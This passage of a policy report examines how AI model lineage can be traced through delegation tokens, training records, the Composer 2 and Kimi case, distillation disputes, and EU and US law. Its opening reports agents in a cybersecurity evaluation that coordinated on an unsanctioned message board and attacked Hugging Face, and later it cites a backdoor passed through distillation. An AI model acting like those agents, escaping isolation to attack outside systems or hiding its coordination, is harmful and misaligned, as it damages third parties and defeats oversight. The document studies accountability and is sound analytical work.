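The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested tracing on a much larger scale. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents, which had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, had probably carried it out. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to make this link, even though the agents ran on its own systems. It described the incident in a technical report in August.

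Investigators could later reconstruct much of what happened. METR's August 2026 report found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. METR estimated that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

These findings depended on evidence of what the agents wrote and did, which delegation tokens could not have replaced. The agents were isolated, so there were no authorised hand-overs between them for tokens to record. Even if each agent had carried a perfect token, all 1,200 tokens would have led straight back to the evaluation. None would have shown that one agent had influenced another, as the messages could. In Surapani and colleagues' terms, the provenance graph had thousands of arrows between the agents, while the delegation graph would have had none.

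The same could happen when agents make models. If one agent posts a dataset on a shared board and another trains model D on it, the first agent is a data parent of D, or close to one, even though it delegated nothing. An investigator would need the board's contents, with a hash and an author for each file, and would have to match the files to the training job's inputs. The incident shows that investigators can sort through this many agents afterwards, at least with the operator's help. It is weaker evidence that they could trace a new model, because they were reconstructing an attack, not a training run.

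### Recording the creation of models

A company could close some of these gaps by making model creation a separate permission. C's token might then contain {read data, create up to two models from M} instead of a general permission to submit jobs. Token formats such as AIP's can already carry permissions for particular tools. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that enforce detailed permissions. One, AC4A, determines which permissions each operation in an application needs. Another, SUDP, ties a person's approval to a standard description of one operation, and a separate custodian carries out only that operation. None of these schemes defines a standard permission to create a model.

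The company could also extend the subset rule to D, so that any agent running on D would start with no more than C's permissions, S₁, until a person had reviewed D. This would prevent the reset described above, but it is only an idea, and it would work only if the system that issues tokens could look up who made D.

That information could come from a required parent field in the training service. The service already needs the base model and the dataset to run. It could also require the requesting agent's token and the exact model the agent runs on before training starts, and store both with D's hash when training ends.

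| Remedy | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate permission to create models | Token formats that could carry it; research systems for detailed permissions | A shared definition, and limits on the number of models |
| Required parent field | OIDC-A's proposed field for an agent's model; a "fine_tune" label in Liu and Yu's prototype | A rule that a training service must refuse jobs without it |
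| Signature linking D's weights to C | Liu and Yu's prototype, tested on text; prototypes that attest training | A test that joins the two |
| Link from a script to its author | Identity systems for running processes | A record of which model wrote the code |

Liu and Yu's "fine_tune" label is the closest these schemes come to recording a model's creation, but they haven't fully checked what such labels should mean. Their method of signing outputs may be more useful. A model's weights are a file like any other output, so a training service could sign the hash of D's weights together with a reference to C's record. If another company ran C, its service would sign too. These signatures would connect the delegation chain to the attestation of training.

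Scripts are harder to cover. Otsuka and colleagues describe systems such as SPIFFE, which give each running process a short-lived identity, and note that these systems authenticate the container, not its content. The identity would show that a script ran on a certain machine but not that GPT-6 Astra wrote it. OpenAI's Control Room can stop research jobs that use agents by refusing them further model output. The last generation in the land-cover run needed no such output, so refusing it would not have stopped the run.

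GPT-6 Astra also didn't need a training service. It had graphics processors and permission to run code, so it could train models without one. A parent field or a special permission would have no effect in that case unless the company took away the agent's general access to the processors.

A check at the point of use would cover more cases. The promotion gate proposed by Tan and colleagues could block any weights that lack a record of how they were made, whether a service, an agent or a script produced them. The company would have to apply the gate to internal use as well as release, because a model that only writes training data for the next model may never reach a customer.

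## Does the record survive when work passes between organisations?

Much of the record is lost, because each firm usually knows only the firms it deals with directly, and few laws require it to pass on what it knows. In two prominent cases from 2026, the public learned what a model may have been derived from through a leaked file name and a competitor's accusations. European rules now call for some of this information, including the names of models used to generate training data. The US state laws focus on how dangerous a model is and contain little about its origins.

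### A model that passes through five firms

Suppose five firms share the tasks in the worked example. The first publishes the base model M. The second uses model A to write a dataset, then sells the dataset. The third, a cloud service, runs the fine-tuning job. The fourth orders the job and owns the result, model B. The fifth pays for access to B and sells agent C to the public.

| Firm | What it knows | What it has to disclose | Who can check |
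|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of M | M's own parents and data | In the EU, a public summary of the training data; further documentation unless an open licence exempts it | EU regulators; testers, for M's weight parent |
| Data supplier | That A wrote the dataset, and from which prompts | Whatever the sales contract requires | The company that runs A, from its logs |
| Cloud service | The customer, the base model and the files | Whatever its contract with the maker of B requires | The maker of B |
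| Maker of B | M, and who sold the dataset | In the EU, B's parents and data if it did enough of the training; elsewhere, mainly what licences demand | EU regulators; testers with the weights |
| Seller of C | The name "B" | Seldom anything about B's parents | Hardly anyone outside the chain |

The data supplier is the weakest point. Laws on AI models mostly place duties on whoever develops or sells the model, and the supplier does neither. The supplier may also regard the prompts it gives A as its main trade secret. If the sales contract doesn't mention A, the maker of B can keep flawless records and still not know which model wrote B's training data.

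### Composer 2

Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model, on 19 March 2026. The launch material mentioned further training of a base model but did not name the base. VentureBeat reports that a developer called Fynn found it within hours by sending the editor's traffic through a program that displays each request. The requests contained a model ID that included "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". This pointed to Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in January with downloadable weights. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

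Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the link within hours and said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* quotes co-founder Aman Sanger as calling it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Fireworks must therefore have known what the base model was before the public did.

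Cursor's research team then published the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains the choice. The team compared possible base models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, knew about coding, and tracked a program's changing state. It trained Kimi K2.5 further on a "code-dominated data mix", then used reinforcement learning on simulated Cursor sessions. Fynn had reasonably inferred from the model ID that Composer 2 was just Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning, but this missed the further training that came first. The report's phrase for the data mix leaves open whether other models wrote any of it.

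Cursor's work with Fireworks shows how detailed a complete record would have to be. During reinforcement learning, Fireworks ran the model to produce attempts at coding tasks, and Cursor trained on the results. After every training step, Cursor uploaded the changes to the weights, and computer clusters in the United States and Europe used them to rebuild the new version. The system could replace the weights partway through an attempt. Two versions of the model could therefore have produced a single training example, and a record that lists only "Composer 2" as the source would not identify either version.

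Moonshot AI's licences contain their own disclosure duty. The licence for Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model, requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met the attribution terms for K2.5 at first, but this is unproven because the agreement with Fireworks may have set different terms. Either way, only Moonshot could have enforced the clause, and it was content. The licence gave Cursor's customers no right to the information, although they had the most use for it.

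On 29 April, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) wrote to Cursor's parent company, Anysphere. They asked which other base models the company had considered, whether anybody had tested Kimi for backdoors, and what its staff had written to each other about whether and when to disclose the model's origin. They wanted the documents by 13 May. Airbnb, which also received a letter, had built a customer service agent on Qwen, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, which reports that neither company immediately commented. Customers would want these questions answered, but the letters went to two companies and create no duty for anyone else.

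Cursor has since become more open about the base model. It says that Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint and that 85% of its computation went into additional training. It also says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. That model will have no outside weight parent, but it could still have data parents.

### Accusations of distillation

The parties to the Composer 2 case soon agreed on the facts. In disputes over distillation, the accuser has records of its model's prompts and responses, and the accused has records of its own training data. Neither side normally shows its records to the other.

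Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers to improve their own models. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and it says the companies bought access from resellers instead. One reseller's network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers.

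| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning; grading of answers; inoffensive replacements for politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods and synchronised timing; request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
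| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use | Request data and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

The grading requests matter for lineage because they would have given Claude the same role as the judge in Kim and Choi's experiment, which affected its students without writing any of their training data. A record that listed only who wrote the training text would omit a model in that role.

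Anthropic's evidence is fairly specific about who made the requests and much weaker about what happened to the answers. Its logs can show that Moonshot's staff collected millions of answers, but not which Kimi model, if any, was trained on them. The MiniMax case comes closest to linking the answers to a particular model, because Anthropic says it watched the collection before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch. Anthropic describes this evidence but hasn't published the logs, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since the companies are its competitors and it uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips.

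The US government made the same accusation in a White House memorandum of 23 April, which called such campaigns deliberate and industrial in scale. According to PC Gamer, the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander". After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build it. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reports that he also described an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Moonshot did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

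China's Ministry of Commerce responded that the accusations lack any actual evidence or legal basis, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry argues that Chinese models have appeared too soon after the American ones for distillation to explain them. It also says that many US companies have distilled Chinese models. The timing argument is weak if companies can redirect their collection within a day, as Anthropic says MiniMax did. The complaint about evidence is stronger, at least against what Anthropic has published.

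The ministry is also right that American developers do the same with Chinese models, although the known example was open. Fortune (2026) reports that the US company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, released in July. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios himself calls distillation legitimate when developers use it to make smaller, more efficient models, but objects to large-scale covert copying. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique and presents the American campaign as political.

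A teacher model is a data parent of its student whether or not the teacher's owner agreed, and its traits can pass to the student either way. But a company that used a teacher without permission has the strongest reason to leave the teacher out of its records, and tests of a finished model are poor at finding its teachers.

An independent examiner might learn more by testing K3 itself, because Moonshot has published its weights, which Willison (2026) puts at 2.8 trillion parameters. The examiner could take the answers that Anthropic sent to the suspect accounts, along with similar answers that it never sent to anyone, and measure how well K3 predicts each set. If K3 predicted the first set clearly better, that would be evidence that it had trained on them. The method borrows from the memorisation test for training transcripts, and in both tests the signal fades as training continues. The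 test would also fail if Moonshot had rewritten the answers or used them only to design tasks, so a negative result would not rule out that Moonshot had used them.

These disputes also affect companies further along the chain. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's answers, Claude is an ancestor of Composer 2 and Inkling. Anthropic didn't say in its post whether Moonshot did this, and Cursor could not have found out from the files it downloaded or from Fireworks.

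### Documentation duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires more disclosure along the chain than any US law discussed here. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has applied to companies that place a new general-purpose model on the EU market. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give a version of it to firms that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation must cover the type and provenance of the training data. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, and companies with older models have until August 2027 to comply.

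The Commission's template for the public summary covers two kinds of parent. One field is for the general-purpose model that a company modified to make the new one. Another is for models that generated synthetic training data, and the company must name these models if they are on the market. For B, the first field would contain M, and the second would contain A if A is on the market. The template has no field for a model that wrote the training code or chose the checkpoint.

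The maker of an open-weight model must still publish the summary, but need not supply the technical documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This exemption is reasonable for information anybody can get from the published files, but a file of weights doesn't reveal the model's data parents.

A company that modifies somebody else's model may itself become a provider with these duties. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested a test based on computation. A modifier becomes a provider if

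C_mod > C_orig / 3

where C_orig is the computation that went into training the original model and C_mod is the computation for the modification. If s is the modifier's share of the total, this means s / (1 − s) > 1/3, or s > 1/4.

Robinson puts Cursor's share of the computation for Composer 2 at three-quarters, which makes the ratio 3, nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, at 85%, the ratio is about 5.7. If those figures are right, and if regulators regard a coding model as general-purpose, Cursor became a provider when it offered Composer 2 in the EU. It would then have had to publish a summary naming Kimi K2.5, regardless of what its launch announcement said.

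A modifier's duties cover only its own modification, so Cursor would not have had to document how Moonshot trained Kimi. The guidelines don't bind the courts. A modifier may not know how much computation the original took. In that case, it can use a third of 10²³ operations, the amount at which the Commission presumes a model to be general-purpose, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original poses systemic risk.

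Computation is a convenient measure but a poor guide to what a model inherits. Dubiński and colleagues passed a backdoor to a student with 90,000 number sequences, a tiny amount of training for a large model. A firm that did the same to M would stay far below the threshold. A chain of small changes can also escape it. Suppose four firms modify a model in turn, and each adds 30% to the computation used to make the version it received. The total grows by a factor of 1.3⁴, or about 2.9. If each firm compares its work only with the version it received, none of them becomes a provider, although together they did nearly two-thirds of the training.

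### Models used only inside a company

The EU rules are least clear about a model like A if its developer never sells it. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, and sets out the provisions that support each side. This uncertainty could matter for lineage even when a company eventually releases the model. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and a model can write a lot of its successor's data in that time.

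The EU AI Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying a system for their own use in the EU. It also covers systems outside the EU if people use their output in the EU. The duties for general-purpose models are harder to apply to models used only internally, because those duties begin when a company places the model on the market. Recital 97 suggests that a provider's own model can be exempt if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

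However, Article 2(6) exempts models that a company developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market or goes into service.

A's developer could argue that building B is research, but that argument seems to fail once A regularly works on a commercial product. B could not exist in its present form without A's script and data, so A's work looks essential to something the company sells. If A also writes ordinary business software, research is not its sole purpose. The exception for testing before release fits tests of A better than it fits A's daily work on other models. However, a court might hesitate to apply rules written mainly for products to a company's research tools. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a company has a respectable legal argument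 for leaving its most important code and data parents out of the public summary.

As Pistillo points out, the Commission's code of practice for the most capable models lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. That gives evaluators a reason to test for the ability, but it doesn't require a list of the models that have used it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The most extensive duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In the passage Pistillo quotes, these developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. They also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

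The law counts computation from the original training run and from later modifications, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting the work into stages. But it doesn't count the computation used to train a teacher model. A company could distil a very large model into a much smaller one and stay below the limit, even if the student had acquired most of the teacher's dangerous skills. The developer must explain how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit or require anyone to name a model's parents. A firm like the maker of B would fall outside the law unless B's total training used an enormous amount of computation.

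When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the text also counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had made it by distilling one and the computation cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original clause shows how a legislature could cover distilled models, but it may not be what New York will enforce. It would also be hard to apply without lineage records, because an official would first have to prove which model the developer had distilled.

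Both states' laws are meant to address catastrophic harm from a few large developers, and their limits are sensible for that purpose. The laws were not designed to help customers find out which models went into a product.

### Approval of single steps

Even if every firm obeys the law, a risk can pass through the whole chain without anyone being able to see it. In the example with five firms, the supplier can honestly approve its dataset, the publisher can honestly approve M, and the cloud service can confirm that it ran the job as ordered. Yet the maker of B may never learn that A wrote the dataset or that A and M share starting weights. With both facts, it would know what to test for.

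*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the same problem inside one company's systems. An agent may have proper permission for each step it takes, yet nobody considered or approved the combined result. The problem is worse between companies, because no single manager can see all the steps and contracts often prevent the firms from sharing what they know.

Responsibility is even harder to trace when an AI system designs the plan and people carry it out. Suppose an engineer at the fourth firm asks A how to build a cheaper support model. A recommends M as the base, suggests the supplier's dataset and proposes a test for choosing the checkpoint. The engineer finds the plan sensible, so the purchasing department buys the data, the legal department checks M's licence and the cloud service runs the job. Every action is now attributed to a person, and delegation tokens would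 record nothing about A because A handed no task to another agent.

Yet A chose the base model, the data and the test, so it is reasonable to call A a selection parent of B in the lineage record. If A favoured a dataset that another copy of A had written, nobody in this chain would be well placed to notice. The purchasing team would have checked the price and the legal team would have checked the licence, and each could reasonably assume that someone else had asked whether the plan was sound.

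Bodkin and colleagues would hold the engineer responsible. This works within the fourth firm if it keeps A's proposal with the approval and asks the engineer to defend the choices. It doesn't extend to the supplier or to M's publisher, who never saw the plan. Some organisation has to answer for the combination, and the maker of B is the natural candidate because it alone decided to combine the parts. But it can answer for them only if its contracts entitle it to know what they contain. At a minimum, the supplier would have to name the exact model that wrote the data and hand over the prompts, and the publisher would have to name M's own base model.

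### A shared registry of models

Private contracts pass information from one firm to the next, but they don't help an investigator who finds a flaw in M and wants to know every model descended from it. A shared registry could help. Each entry would contain the hash of a model's weights, the name of its maker and links to its parents' entries. An investigator could follow the links forwards from M to B, which nobody could do for the descendants of LAION-5B.

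Trade secrecy is a serious objection to disclosing a list of data parents and prompts, which can reveal a good part of a company's method. It is a weak objection to disclosing the name of the base model, which reveals much less. Cursor withheld that name at launch, yet soon afterwards published a report on its training stages, its numerical formats and the design of its reward for short answers. VentureBeat's explanation is that a company valued at nearly $30 billion as an AI developer had commercial reasons not to advertise a Chinese base model. Such embarrassment is understandable, but it gives customers no reason to accept the omission.

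For the sensitive fields, a company could publish only a hash of its list of parent models, with a long random number added to the list before hashing. Without the random number, a rival could hash a few likely guesses, such as "Kimi K2.5", and see which one matched. The company would show the list to a regulator on request, and could not secretly change it beforehand. But nobody could search the hashed lists for a flawed model's descendants, so either a trusted operator would have to hold the readable lists, or every company would have to check its own when somebody reported a flaw.

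When M's weights are open, anyone can download it, and its publisher can't know what they make from it. The registry would depend on the makers of new models to report their parents, and a company that hid a teacher model from its competitor would hide it from the registry too. Hosting companies could fill part of this gap. Fireworks had to know which base model it was running for Cursor, and a trillion-parameter model needs so much hardware that many firms will rent it. A rule that hosts must register the models they train would miss small models and companies with their own chips, but a regulator could at least describe those exceptions.

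Registering every model would burden small developers. If an entry took half an hour, registering the two million models on Hugging Face would take a million hours, or more than 500 people working for a year, mostly for models that hardly anyone uses. Requiring registration only above a certain number of users or amount of computation would avoid this, but it would break the chain wherever a registered model descended from an unregistered one. The remedy is to require the developer of each registered model to list all its known ancestors back to the nearest registered one, so that the work falls on the large firm that chose to build on a hobbyist's model.

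A limited registry that lists the base models of every widely used product publicly and data parents under seal seems worth the effort. It would have required Cursor to name Kimi at launch. It would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and Moonshot, but a false entry would have given investigators a dated statement to check against Anthropic's logs. The registry would apply only in countries whose governments adopted it, and in 2026 the two governments with most of the leading developers were accusing each other's companies of copying.
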